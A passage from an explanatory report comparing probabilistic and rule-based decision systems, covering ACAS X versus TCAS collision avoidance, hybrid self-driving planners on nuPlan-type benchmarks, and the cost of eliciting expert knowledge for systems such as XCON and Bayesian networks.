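The table gives costs for exact states, but sensor readings in flight never determine the state exactly. Once a second, ACAS X updates its belief state from new readings, averages each command's costs using the weights in the belief state, and selects the command with the lowest average cost.

In the small example, suppose that the aircraft are one step from passing and the belief state gives a 60% chance that ours is one level above the other and a 40% chance that it is one level below. A command to climb would cost 35 in the first case and 935 in the second, for an average of 395. A command to descend would cost 575 on average, and doing nothing would cost 250. Doing nothing has the lowest average cost because either command might well cause a collision. If the chance of being above rises to 90%, the average cost of a climb drops to 125 and the system commands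 one. A program that used only the best estimate would command a climb at both 60% and 90%. TCAS handles the same difficulty with a written rule to give no command if the other aircraft's track is highly uncertain, but somebody had to choose the threshold.

The averaging is an approximation, since the costs in the table are calculated as if the state were known exactly at every step. The designers accepted this approximation because looking up and averaging table entries takes little onboard computing.

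Computation spared the designers of ACAS X from specifying a command for each of 10 million states, but they still had to choose the costs, and no fact determines how many unnecessary commands are worth one near-collision. They kept revising the costs until experts found the commands acceptable. According to Katz and colleagues, this tuning took 15 months of alternating between simulations and adjustments, made by hand or by automated search. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* adds that early versions had costs only for near-collisions and a few kinds of command, but that the developers later needed many more to get acceptable behaviour. They also added costs, applied during flight, that discourage descents near the ground and enforce coordination with other aircraft.

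### The 2012 simulations

Lincoln Laboratory, the MIT research centre that developed ACAS X for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), compared an early version of the system with TCAS in simulations. Some simulations replayed radar recordings of more than 100,000 encounters in which TCAS had issued a command. Others used statistical models of US air traffic, models of particular procedures, and a set of unlikely encounters chosen to be hard to resolve.

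The main measure was the risk ratio, the probability of a near-collision with the system divided by the probability without it. The ratio was 0.0896 for TCAS and 0.0480 for ACAS X, so the risk was about 46% lower with ACAS X. The paper also calls this a 54% improvement in safety, but by its own figures 54% is the share of the TCAS risk that remained. ACAS X issued 40% fewer commands than TCAS overall, and 56% fewer in encounters where aircraft were intentionally passing 500 feet apart vertically.

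The exception was approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, where the count rose from 7,580 to 10,363 (reported in the paper as a 38% increase, though it is nearer 37%). The developers had left parallel approaches out of the model used to compute the table, because these flights are close together but pose little risk unless someone makes a mistake. The computation covered every state in that model, but the model did not include the possibility that two aircraft flying side by side might be landing.

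These results favour ACAS X, but its developers both tuned and tested it. After each of six runs, they checked its performance on all four sources of encounters and adjusted the logic in response, so it may do better on those encounters than on new ones. Still, the simulations compared the two systems directly on identical encounters and showed that ACAS X could reduce both collisions and unnecessary commands at the same time.

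### Later studies and the pilot problem

Later studies found a smaller safety gain but an even larger drop in commands. A study using encounters modelled on European radar data, summarised by the Dutch researchers, found ACAS Xa 16% to 24% safer than TCAS II when pilots followed the commands, with about 60% fewer commands. The safety advantage grew to 47% when one of the two pilots did not respond. A model that allows for more varied pilot behaviour ought to help most in such situations, and one of this kind arose over Überlingen.

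The Dutch researchers then questioned how earlier studies handled altimeter errors. Those studies had simulated each encounter without the errors and corrected the resulting distances afterwards. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* instead used Monte Carlo simulation, running encounters many times with random sensor errors included from the start. The usual correction often underestimated the number of near-collisions, and by more for ACAS Xa than for TCAS II. In encounters with turns but no changes in vertical speed, the corrected estimate was 5.3% too low for TCAS II and 38.8% too low for ACAS Xa.

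The correction fails because a small error can change the sequence of commands. In one run of an encounter where only one crew responded, TCAS II commanded that crew to level off and climb, and the aircraft passed 1,380 feet apart vertically. In another run with slightly different sensor errors, it commanded the crew to keep descending, and the aircraft passed 53 feet apart. Over 20 runs, the encounter produced 13 near-collisions with TCAS II and 5 with ACAS Xa.

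ACAS Xa was also more sensitive to sensor errors than TCAS II when aircraft changed their vertical speed, even though its main selling point is its handling of uncertainty. The researchers suggest that its developers may not have consistently included sensor errors when they optimised the logic, and so may have tuned it too closely to clean data. The cruder rules of TCAS II may have been more robust because nobody had optimised them in such detail.

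The largest factor was how the pilots responded, rather than which system they used. The test used encounters that would have ended in a near-collision without any system. When each crew had a 10% chance of ignoring every command, between 1.0% and 2.1% of these encounters still ended in a near-collision, depending on the system and the type of encounter. When crews always responded in the standard way, the figure stayed below 0.4%. Crews who could change their minds after a later command did better than those who could not. Some Airbus aircraft now avoid the problem by letting the autopilot carry out the command.

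The study tested a development version of ACAS Xa at a single altitude, without the satellite-based position data that ACAS Xa can use and TCAS II mostly cannot. Its mix of encounter types also differed from that of real traffic. The results are therefore better evidence of where each system is weak than of which is safer overall.

### Approval without deployment

A table of costs is much harder for an engineer to check than a rule, and Kochenderfer and colleagues raised this as a certification concern in 2010. They thought reviewers would have to be convinced of the method that produced the table, since they might not be able to follow the table itself. Simulation and flight tests would still provide most of the evidence.

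The development process worked, but it was slow. Developers flew 279 scripted encounters with ACAS Xa, which exposed several performance problems. A later nine-month trial on flights across the United States led to changes in the traffic alerts and the tracking software. Researchers have also applied formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check behaviour under stated assumptions, to a compressed form of the ACAS X tables. An industry committee completed the technical standards for ACAS Xa in 2018.

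Both TCAS and ACAS X were accepted international standards by October 2025, when Katz and colleagues published their review. The review describes ACAS X as better at handling uncertainty and easier to update, because manufacturers can load a new table instead of translating complicated rules into code. Several of its authors helped develop ACAS X, so the assessment is expert but not independent.

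The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found no ACAS Xa systems in service when it published *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* in January 2026. Boeing and Airbus would not install equipment that they could not certify for European airspace, and European regulators accepted the ACAS Xa standard only in March 2025. The FAA stopped certifying new TCAS designs in 2022, but manufacturers may still produce existing ones, and no regulation requires airlines to switch. The evidence that ACAS Xa is safer than TCAS II therefore comes almost entirely from simulations, whereas TCAS II has been in service for three decades.

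### The Potomac collision

On 29 January 2025, a regional jet on approach to Reagan National Airport in Washington, D.C., collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The jet had TCAS II and the helicopter had no collision avoidance system.

The crew of PSA Airlines Flight 5342 received a traffic alert 19 seconds before colliding with an Army helicopter, but no avoidance command. TCAS II is designed to withhold all such commands below about 900 feet during a descent. The jet was just over 300 feet above the river when it collided. ACAS Xa has the same low-altitude limits and would not have issued a command either. In a simulation of the accident, ACAS Xa's only advantage for the jet's crew was a traffic alert 8 seconds earlier (Wagner, 2026, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*).

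The history of the limit shows how a rule can outlast its purpose. Early versions of TCAS could not distinguish aircraft in the air from those on the ground, so traffic near the runway triggered commands in arriving aircraft. The limit stopped these false alarms. Modern transponders, the radio devices that identify an aircraft to others, can report whether it is on the ground, but the NTSB found that nobody had adjusted the limit to use this information. The developers of ACAS Xa replaced the logic for choosing commands but kept the old limit on when to give them.

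Lincoln Laboratory reran the encounter for the investigators with the limit lowered to 300 feet, running each version at least 100 times with different sensor errors. With the lower limit, TCAS II reduced the risk of a near-collision by more than 65% compared with the existing system, and ACAS Xa reduced it by more than 90%. The probabilistic logic did better once the limit allowed it to act, but this was a single encounter, and the simulated pilots obeyed every command. A real crew close to landing would have had little time and many other tasks. The laboratory also tried a draft version for helicopters, ACAS Xr, on the Black Hawk. ACAS Xr cut the risk by more than half without any change to the jet's equipment.

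Lowering the altitude limit could bring back some of the unnecessary commands it was meant to prevent. In January 2026 the NTSB recommended that the FAA evaluate a lower limit for future systems (FlightGlobal, *Collision inquiry seeks lower altitude threshold for inhibiting alerts*). The NTSB later objected that a House bill asked only for a study of whether a lower limit was feasible.

Funk (2026) reported on 17 November, in *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*, that lawmakers had agreed to require airliners and other civilian aircraft to carry equipment that shows pilots the positions of nearby aircraft. They had not yet agreed on the rules for military aircraft or passed the bill.

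## The case for combining the two, and the tests on driving software

ACAS Xa already combines the two approaches. It uses probabilities to choose its commands but keeps the written altitude limit from TCAS II. Supporters of hybrid systems recommend a similar division in general. They would use estimation or learning where the world is noisy, for instance to work out where other vehicles are heading, and written rules where a limit must hold, such as the minimum gap in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

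Iberraken and Adouane (2023), in *Safety of autonomous vehicles*, argued for combining the two approaches after surveying the software of driverless cars. Engineers can analyse and extend software based on explicit mathematical models, but the models have to be accurate. Learned software doesn't need such a model, but it is hard to prove anything about its behaviour. Iberraken and Adouane thought a good balance could make up for the limits of each.

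### Three ways to share a decision

In one arrangement, a learned model proposes an action and written rules check it. If the proposed path would make the car hit something or leave the road, the program rejects it and brakes or takes a simpler path. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) gives SafetyNet and InterFuser as two driving systems of this kind. The check catches only dangers that it tests for and that the sensors have detected. It can also reject too much. If road works close a lane and the rules forbid crossing the line, the car will stop and stay there.

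Other designs reverse the roles, so that a written procedure lists possible paths and a learned model scores them. The procedure can ensure that the car is physically able to drive every listed path. But the model cannot choose a path that is missing from the list, and nothing prevents it from giving a dangerous path the highest score.

A switch can also select one of two complete systems. *SAH-Drive* (Fan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) does this with a rule-based planner and a learned one. A written formula scores the best path from each. If only one path is acceptable, the switch takes it. If both are poor, it takes the learned planner's path, since that planner is more likely to find a way out. If both are acceptable, the switch chooses based on each planner's recent scores, and it returns to the rule-based planner after a run of excellent scores. If the formula overrates a path, the switch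 may choose that path even though the other planner had found a safe one.

### Driving planners as a test

A driverless car's planner is the software that chooses its path and speed for the next few seconds. Researchers have run rule-based, learned and hybrid planners on the same scenarios, and few other fields offer such direct comparisons.

The comparisons below are only partly relevant to the dispute, because most of the learned planners imitate drivers. Their developers train them on recordings to produce the path that a human would probably have taken. Unlike ACAS X, such a planner doesn't keep a belief state or weigh how bad each possible outcome would be, so it is not an explicit state estimator. If one beats a rule-based planner, that is evidence for learning from examples but not for belief states. Iberraken and Adouane describe a design closer to an estimator, in which a Bayesian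 network decides on lane changes and a conventional controller steers, but the comparisons don't include it.

Most of the tests use nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of recorded driving. The planner controls one car for 15 seconds and gets a score from 0 to 100 based on progress, comfort, keeping to the speed limit and distance from danger. A collision that is the car's fault usually reduces the score to zero, as does leaving the road. The other road users either repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does ("non-reactive" traffic) or adjust their speed to the vehicle in front ("reactive" traffic). The planner receives a detailed map and the exact position of everything around the car.

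### PDM-Closed, step by step

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, built PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner that later studies most often use for comparison. It extends the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula from 2000 for following another car:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v ÷ v₀)^δ − (s* ÷ s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s* a safety margin. The engineer sets the maximum acceleration a and the exponent δ by hand. Suppose a is 1 m/s², δ is 4 and the safety margin is 20 m, and the car is travelling at 10 m/s with a target speed of 15 m/s. With a gap of 40 m, it accelerates at 0.55 m/s². At 20 m it brakes gently, at 0.2 m/s², and at 10 m it brakes at 3.2 m/s².

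PDM-Closed uses this formula inside a larger procedure:

1. It searches the map for lanes that lead to the destination and takes their centreline as its route.
2. It forecasts that every vehicle and pedestrian will keep its present speed and direction for 8 seconds.
3. It generates 15 possible paths. They combine five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, with three positions: on the centreline, a metre to the left and a metre to the right. IDM controls the speed along each path.
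4. It simulates how the car would actually follow each path over the next 4 seconds.
5. It scores the results for safety, traffic rules, progress and comfort, with a formula very similar to nuPlan's own.
6. It takes the path with the highest score, unless that path leads to a collision within 2 seconds, in which case it makes an emergency stop.

No part of this procedure comes from training, yet PDM-Closed scored 92 to 93 on 1,118 ordinary scenarios. The best learned planner in the 2023 study scored 72 to 73, and the old IDM formula alone scored 76 to 77. Without the crude forecast in step 2, PDM-Closed's score with reactive traffic fell from 92 to 86.

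The same team won the 2023 nuPlan competition with a hybrid, but this is limited evidence for hybrids because the winner drove exactly as PDM-Closed did and only predicted better. The competition also rewarded planners for predicting where the human driver had gone over 8 seconds. The hybrid's learned part adjusted the path only beyond the first 2 seconds, and the simulated car's controller used only those first 2 seconds.

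### Ordinary and hard scenarios

Learned planners have since improved. *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (Zheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presented the Diffusion Planner, which learns by removing random noise added to recorded paths. To plan a drive, it starts from noise and refines the noise into a path for its own car, together with predictions for nearby cars.

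Engineers can steer this process with written formulas, without retraining the model. In one example, a car given only a formula for avoiding collisions swerved off the road to escape a vehicle approaching from behind. It stayed on the road after the developers added a second formula requiring it to do so.

The table gives nuPlan scores from Look and from Zheng and colleagues. The hybrid version adds a step that shifts the learned path in various ways and chooses among the results with a written formula. The lattice planner is one of Look's own rule-based planners.

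| Planner | Ordinary, non-reactive | Ordinary, reactive | Hard, non-reactive | Hard, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92.8 | 92.1 | 65.1 | 75.2 |
| Lattice planner (rules) | 90.0 | 90.4 | 75.3 | 79.3 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 89.9 | 82.8 | 76.0 | 69.2 |
| Diffusion Planner with rules (hybrid) | 94.3 | 92.9 | 78.9 | 82.0 |
| Recorded human drive | 93.5 | 80.3 | 86.0 | 68.8 |

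The hybrid scores highest of the four planners in every column, which is probably the best evidence from driving for using rules to choose among learned proposals. The comparison between pure rules and pure learning is less clear. With non-reactive traffic, PDM-Closed scores about 3 points higher than the Diffusion Planner in ordinary scenarios and 11 points lower in hard ones. With reactive traffic, PDM-Closed scores higher in both.

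PDM-Closed may have succeeded partly because its scoring formula resembles the test's. The lattice planner, which has its own formula, came within 3 points of it in ordinary scenarios, so the advantage is perhaps small there. It may matter more in unfamiliar conditions. Zheng and colleagues also used 200 hours of recordings from a delivery vehicle that travels in cycle lanes. The Diffusion Planner scored 92.1 on these and PDM-Closed 81.0, a gap the researchers attributed to features of PDM-Closed that its designers had tailored to nuPlan.

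### How researchers chose the hard cases

The hard set comes from *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* (2023), which concluded that rule-based planners do well in ordinary scenarios but struggle in rare ones. However, the set consists of scenarios in which PDM-Closed had done badly, so it will make PDM-Closed look weaker than equally able planners.

The lattice planner is a useful check because nobody used its failures to select the scenarios. It generates many smooth curves around the route, discards those that would cause a collision and uses a written formula to choose the best of the rest. On the hard set, it scored 75.3 with non-reactive traffic, about the same as the learned planner, and 10 points more than the learned planner with reactive traffic. The hard-set results are therefore better evidence about PDM-Closed than about rules in general.

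Researchers can also construct rare cases. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) introduced interPlan, a small set of nuPlan scenarios with added obstacles, pedestrians, accident sites and road works. PDM-Closed scored only 42 overall and zero at accident sites. It cannot change lanes, which a car must do to get past a blocked lane.

Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *RAD-LAD*, tested whether this limit applied to rule-based planners in general or only to PDM-Closed. Their rule-based planner, RAD, adds the missing abilities to PDM-Closed. It recomputes the route at every step, considers neighbouring lanes (including oncoming ones) and favours paths that end closer to the destination. If the way is blocked, it relaxes the penalties for leaving the road or driving on the wrong side.

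RAD scored 72 on interPlan. LAD, a learned planner based on a small language model, scored 40, and the Diffusion Planner scored 25. The highest score, 74, came from a hybrid that uses a written formula to score LAD's path alongside the rule-made ones. Most of PDM-Closed's trouble on interPlan therefore came from manoeuvres that its designers had left out. Once RAD's designers had added those manoeuvres, learning raised the score by only 2 points.

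Ghosh and colleagues designed RAD knowing where PDM-Closed failed, so RAD's score may overstate how well it drives. RAD is also not purely handwritten, because some of its possible paths come from a library that an algorithm extracted from human driving. The researchers expect rules to help little in situations that call for interpretation, such as a crowded junction where it is unclear who has right of way.

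### How the other traffic behaves

In nuPlan's reactive mode, the other cars use the IDM formula. They stick to the middle of their lanes and respond only to whatever is directly ahead, so they never swerve or make room for someone. This seems to cause trouble in the last row of the table, where the recorded human drives score 86.0 on the hard set when the surrounding traffic repeats its recorded movements, but only 68.8 among IDM cars. The human driver's path is the same in both tests, but it doesn't fit the way the IDM cars move.

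Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, replaced IDM with a learned traffic model for the cars nearest the one being tested, then reran the planners on the hard set and a random selection of scenarios.

| | Random, IDM traffic | Random, learned traffic | Hard, IDM traffic | Hard, learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 91.6 | 90.6 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| Diffusion Planner | 83.2 | 88.5 | 68.8 | 75.7 |
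| Recorded human drive | 75.9 | 94.3 | 68.8 | 85.9 |

Changing the traffic reversed the ranking of the two planners on the hard set. In the random scenarios, PDM-Closed stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from 8 points to 2. Peng and colleagues concluded that rule-based planners had benefited from the simplicity of the IDM cars. This is plausible, because IDM cars never leave their lanes and are therefore easy to predict.

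Their traffic was also more realistic by several measures, including the variety of paths and the time cars left before a possible collision. But the traffic model and the Diffusion Planner are both diffusion models trained on recorded driving, so the planner may have benefited from traffic that behaves as it would. The hard set is also still the one researchers selected because PDM-Closed failed on it.

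### When caution pays

PDM-Closed is a cautious planner, which helps in some scenarios and hurts in others. Fan and colleagues compared it on interPlan with Diffusion-ES, a bolder learned planner. PDM-Closed scored 48 and Diffusion-ES 13 when pedestrians stepped into the road unexpectedly, but PDM-Closed scored 9 and Diffusion-ES 52 when the task was to overtake. A planner's average score therefore depends on how many scenarios of each kind the test contains.

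Fan and colleagues' switch was meant to combine the strengths of both planners, and it largely did on these two tasks, scoring 47 for the pedestrians and 78 for overtaking. Over all of interPlan, SAH-Drive scored 64, against 62 with only its learned planner and 40 with only its rules, so the switch added 2 points to the learned planner's score. Even the learned planner was partly rule-based, since a written formula scored its paths and the program blended the best of them with PDM-Closed's. In ordinary scenarios, SAH-Drive scored 89 to 90, slightly below PDM-Closed alone.

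Road works show what happens when caution goes too far. In *Dash2Sim*, Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026) turned dashcam videos from 17 US cities into simulated scenes. They used street-level photographs to work out each scene's scale and position, and an independent public map for the roads. To remove faulty reconstructions, they replayed the human's drive in each scene and kept the 2,201 scenes where that drive scored above 90. They chose the scenes for the road works, not for any planner's failures, and did not train the planners on them for the main comparison. The scores below are for non-reactive traffic.

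| Planner | Score | Scenes with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Pluto with rules (hybrid) | 57.5 | 4.7% |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 53.0 | 2.2% |
| Pluto (learned) | 32.7 | 10.5% |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 24.0 | 51.8% |
| PlanTF (learned) | 17.7 | 4.3% |

The Diffusion Planner crashed in half the scenes. PlanTF rarely crashed but barely moved, which greatly lowers a nuPlan score. PDM-Closed had the fewest collisions but also made little progress, because cones often direct traffic into a lane the planner cannot enter. A test that counted only collisions would have ranked PDM-Closed first and PlanTF second.

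The main scores count only the lanes that the human driver used, because a lane behind cones is closed even if the map shows it as open. When the researchers allowed every mapped lane, the hybrid's score rose to 68.8 and PDM-Closed's to 57.4, while the best purely learned planner reached 43.0. Removing all moving traffic changed most scores only slightly, so the layout of the road works caused most of the difficulty.

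The learned planners had probably seen few road works in training, and PlanTF improved after training on scenes from even one of the cities. With scenes from all 17, it did about as well as the Diffusion Planner, still far behind the rules. The simulation also lacks traffic lights, and the videos show only daytime driving in good weather. Keeping only scenes in which the human driver scored above 90 may also have removed some where good driving meant braking hard.

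### Imperfect perception

All the planners so far were given the exact position of every object. A real car has to rely on cameras and other sensors, and a rule that works with exact positions may fail with uncertain ones. To test this, Look used UniAD, a learned driving model that detects objects in camera images, forecasts their movements and plans a path. The study replaced only UniAD's planner. The resulting hybrid closely follows the general principle, using learning for the noisy images and written procedures for the driving.

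The sixteen replacement planners paired each of four textbook methods for finding a path with each of four for deciding how to drive along it. They ran in HUGSIM, a simulator that produces realistic camera images from recordings of real drives and can insert extra cars. Over 436 scenarios, UniAD's own planner scored 32.0 out of 100. Nine of the replacements scored higher and seven scored lower. The best, which scored 41.8, searches for a path that the car can physically follow around stationary obstacles, then optimises the steering and speed over the next 3 seconds while checking the forecast position of each moving car.

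The gain over UniAD's planner depended on what the inserted car did:

| Inserted car | UniAD's planner | Best textbook planner | Gain (± one standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 26.6 | 45.4 | +18.8 ± 4.2 |
| Oncoming | 12.5 | 30.3 | +17.8 ± 4.1 |
| Same direction | 44.0 | 54.9 | +10.8 ± 3.4 |
| No inserted car | 59.3 | 67.4 | +8.1 ± 3.0 |
| Steering at the vehicle | 13.9 | 12.9 | −1.0 ± 2.8 |

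Caution does not explain the textbook planner's gain. It started more slowly, but its gain was largest where the two planners drove at similar speeds (+14.6) and smallest where it was much slower (+4.0). All sixteen textbook planners had fewer collisions per unit of driving time than UniAD's planner. Most of them lost points because they drove too slowly to get far, and only the best two covered more of the route than UniAD's planner did.

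The study tested only one learned model. A newer one, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios with its own planner. HUGSIM also ignores the direction of traffic, so it doesn't penalize a planner for using the oncoming lane. The textbook planner that did best in this study scored 81.6 in nuPlan's ordinary scenarios, below the lattice planner's 90.0.

Both planners received the same perception, so comparing their runs shows where some of the faults lay. UniAD's learned planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of them the textbook planner completed the route, so the perception was good enough and the fault lay in the learned planner. In another 131 of them both planners hit a car, and the fault could lie in either the perception or the planning.

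When a car steered at the vehicle, UniAD's forecasts did not include the turn, so the textbook planner, which checked its path against those forecasts, found the path clear. UniAD's own planner drove faster and sometimes passed before the other car arrived, while the slower textbook planner was still in the way. Look suggests combining the two by checking learned proposals for collisions at each moment of the forecast. This would probably have prevented some of the crashes into standing cars, but a check that relied on the same forecasts would miss a car that turns unexpectedly.

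## What it costs to put expert knowledge into each kind of system

The rule-based driving planner RAD outscored PDM-Closed because its designers had added manoeuvres that the older planner lacked. This kind of work accounts for much of the expense of an expert system. Researchers use the term "knowledge acquisition bottleneck" to mean that the difficulty of getting knowledge from people and keeping it up to date limits these programs more than computing power does.

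*Knowledge Engineering* traces the idea of separating knowledge from code to DENDRAL, a program for working out chemical structures. In an early version, carbon's atomic weight of 12 was written into a function, and programmers had to edit that function whenever a new element came up. They later moved such facts into separate data structures, where adding one was trivial, but an expert's judgement was much harder to move.

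### Why elicitation is slow

Experts often know how to do something but can't explain how they do it. For *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis* (2013), which reports research from around 1990, Kalagnanam and Henrion interviewed three motorcycle mechanics about finding engine faults. One refused to give any rules. He said that the symptoms were quite straightforward and that the right tests by eye and ear would locate the faulty part exactly. He could not describe those tests, except to say that they came from years of experience.

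The other two mechanics did supply rules, but these sometimes differed markedly. Their estimates of how long each test took differed by up to a factor of three, though they agreed on which tests took longest. They did not agree even on which parts failed most often. Kalagnanam and Henrion thought this was probably because mechanics at dealerships see new motorcycles and those in independent garages see older ones. Both mechanics may therefore have been right about their own customers' motorcycles, and an average of their answers might have suited neither workshop.

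Another difficulty is that the knowledge engineer, the person who turns an expert's knowledge into a program, usually knows far less about the subject than the expert. The words an expert uses with a novice are probably too coarse for a program that has to perform like an expert. Buchanan and Shortliffe found the beginning hardest, when the engineer and the expert have to settle which concepts the program will use. After that, the rules accumulate quickly until testing starts.

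An expert proposed a change to MYCIN, an engineer made it, and old cases were rerun overnight. If an old case now went wrong, the two discussed it and started again. If not, the expert tried new cases, and if one failed, they also started again. They stopped only when a substantial number of new cases had passed. MYCIN's designers had hoped that experts could ignore how the program combined its certainty factors, but an expert sometimes had to understand this to judge what a new rule would do.

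### XCON, from 250 rules to 6,200

R1, the program that configured VAX computers for Digital Equipment Corporation, took little work to start but a lot to maintain. McDermott's *The Formative Years* (1981) describes its first two years. The prototype had about 250 rules, took about three person-months to build and could configure simple orders correctly. McDermott guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed, but five months later it had about 750 rules, so the true figure had been nearer a third. Handling special situations had taken twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

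McDermott found most of these rules by showing configuration experts the program's output and asking what was wrong with it. A single mistake would remind them of related situations and usually led to several new rules. Once the experts had explained what they knew, adding it to the program was straightforward. The program also needed eight to ten details about each of 420 components. Digital had no single source for them, so assembling the database took another three person-months.

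Digital then had six experts check the program's work on 50 orders. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the rest, and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. By then, the program had taken less than a person-year to develop. But McDermott also reported that the larger part of the project had little to do with AI and consisted of explaining to a growing number of people at Digital what the program was and why it would never be finished in the way they expected of software.

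Maintaining the program took far more work. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that the program, by then called XCON, had 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year. That is roughly 12 rules every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change, and Digital was rewriting it in a new rule language designed for easier maintenance. Wright (1993) called the effort of keeping the rules current, consistent and valid the most serious drawback to emerge after the program went into service.

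Part of this cost would have arisen without rules, because Digital's products kept changing and any program that configured them would have needed the new information. The growing difficulty of each change is better evidence against large rule bases. The engineers of TCAS II had the same problem when a repair to one part of its logic had unexpected effects elsewhere. XCON still seems to have been worth the money. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a set of lecture notes, puts the saving at about $25 million a year and the number of orders processed by 1986 at 80,000.

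XCON's subject was limited because Digital sold a finite list of parts. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat began Cyc in 1984 to record common sense, the everyday knowledge that manuals leave out, which has no such limit. Decades later, its staff were still adding to its millions of statements.

### Did the bottleneck stop expert systems?

In 1985, forecasters expected the market for expert systems to be about 200 times larger in 1990 than in 1981. Gaines (2000), in *Knowledge Science and Technology*, found that the industry's growth had fallen far short of this forecast. Most of the companies on a list of more than 60 expert-system products had disappeared or moved to other business.

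*Knowledge Acquisition*, an account of the computer scientist Tom Gruber's work, attributes businesses' choice of relational databases over expert systems to the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, the difficulty of putting experts' knowledge into a system. Relational databases store facts in tables. They cannot reason as an expert system can, but they are far easier to build and maintain.

Gaines gave a different explanation, that the technology spread under another name. Companies adopted "business rules", written conditions that sit between a database and its users, and stopped calling them artificial intelligence. Some expert systems also worked as promised. At the drug company Eli Lilly, one took on 40 hours a month of a fermentation specialist's work. The specialist and many of the plant's other experienced staff retired in 1993, so anyone revising the rules later would have had fewer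 people to ask.

The two explanations are compatible. Business rules mostly encode policies that a company has already written down, so they are easy to collect. Knowledge is hardest to collect when it exists only in someone's head.

### Ripple-down rules

Paul Compton and R. Jansen maintained GARVAN-ES1, an expert system that interpreted thyroid tests, and in 1988 they proposed a way to maintain rules with less effort. They had concluded that experts' explanations largely justify a decision in the case at hand, and that treating them as general rules is a mistake. In their method, ripple-down rules, a new rule is therefore added only when the program gets a case wrong, and it applies only in that context.

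Suppose the pump program starts with the rule "if the temperature is high, stop the pump". An engineer wrote it after a pump overheated in the middle of a long run, and the program has stored that case. Later the program stops a pump that was only warming up. It shows the engineer both cases and asks for a difference between them. "The pressure is normal" won't do, because the pressure was normal in the stored case too. "The pump started less than ten minutes ago" is true only of the new case, so the program accepts it and attaches an exception:

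- If the temperature is high, stop the pump.
  - Except: if the pump started less than ten minutes ago, keep it running.

The program tries the exception only after the first rule has matched, so the exception cannot affect a pump with a normal temperature. The engineer can add it without reading the rest of the rules. People seem to find this form natural. Gaines mentions an early experiment in encoding an oil company's procedures manual, in which rules with exceptions fit best.

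The method protects only the cases it has stored. If a pump really overheats in its first five minutes, the new exception will keep it running. If another branch of the rules stops pumps for high pressure, the engineer may have to enter the warm-up exception there too. The rules improve only after someone who knows the right answer notices a mistake.

### The numbers an estimator needs

An estimator's designers have fewer rules to reconcile but many more numbers to find. Onísko, Lucas and Druzdzel, in *Comparison of Rule-Based and Bayesian Network Approaches in Medical Diagnostic Systems*, give an example from liver disease with 18 yes-or-no variables: three risk factors, three disorders and 12 symptoms and test results. These can combine in 2¹⁸ ways, or 262,144. A full table needs a probability for every combination except the last, which follows because they all add up to one, so the designer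 would have to supply 262,143 numbers. (The paper gives 131,072, which is 2¹⁷.)

A Bayesian network needs far fewer numbers than a full joint probability table, but a symptom with ten possible causes still takes 1,024, one for each combination of causes. No physician could sensibly estimate the symptom's probability in a patient with exactly the second, fifth and ninth causes.

The usual remedy is a shortcut called noisy-OR. The designer assumes that each cause can produce the effect by itself, though not always, and that whatever stops one cause from working is independent of whatever stops the others. The expert then gives one number per cause. Many designers add a "leak", the probability that the effect appears without any of the listed causes.

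Suppose that a worn bearing raises the pump's temperature with probability 0.8 and a blocked valve with probability 0.6, and that the leak is 0.05. If both faults are present, the temperature stays normal only if the bearing, the valve and everything unlisted all fail to raise it:

P(high) = 1 − (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.05) = 1 − 0.076 ≈ 0.92

The expert never had to think about the two faults together. Ten causes require 11 numbers instead of 1,024, and the whole liver example requires 43 instead of 262,143.

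Larger networks need this kind of saving. QMR-BN, a network for internal medicine, covers almost 600 diseases and about 4,000 findings. It needs about 40,000 causal strengths, one for each link between a disease and a finding, plus a leak probability for each finding. According to Henrion and colleagues, its developers converted most of these from the scores in an earlier diagnostic program, so they did not have to ask physicians 40,000 new questions. But people had spent years compiling those scores.

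Pathfinder, a program for diagnosing lymph node diseases, uses more than 75,000 probabilities. For each finding, its developers had an expert group the diseases in which it was about equally likely, then give one set of probabilities per group. Experts find it much easier to judge that a finding is about equally likely in two diseases than to estimate its probability in either.

Even a single probability can be hard to get from someone who dislikes numbers. Decision analysts sometimes use a probability wheel, a disc with a coloured sector. The expert says whether the event is more or less likely than a spinner landing on the colour, and the analyst adjusts the sector until the expert cannot choose. The sector's share of the disc is then the probability. People also tend to give answers too close to 0 or 1, so analysts first ask them to imagine extreme and unexpected outcomes. This takes time,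 much of which would be wasted on numbers that hardly matter. Henrion and colleagues recommend varying each number over its plausible range and spending more effort on it only if the recommended decision changes. If the decision about a pump changes only when the probability of a fault crosses 20%, the analyst doesn't need to know whether that probability is 70% or 80%.

### One orchard, two advisers

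A few researchers have built the same system both ways. In *An Experimental Comparison of Knowledge Engineering for Expert Systems*, Henrion and Cooley (1987) built two systems for root disorders in apple trees, one using rules and the other using an influence diagram, which is a Bayesian network that also includes the available decisions and the value of each outcome.

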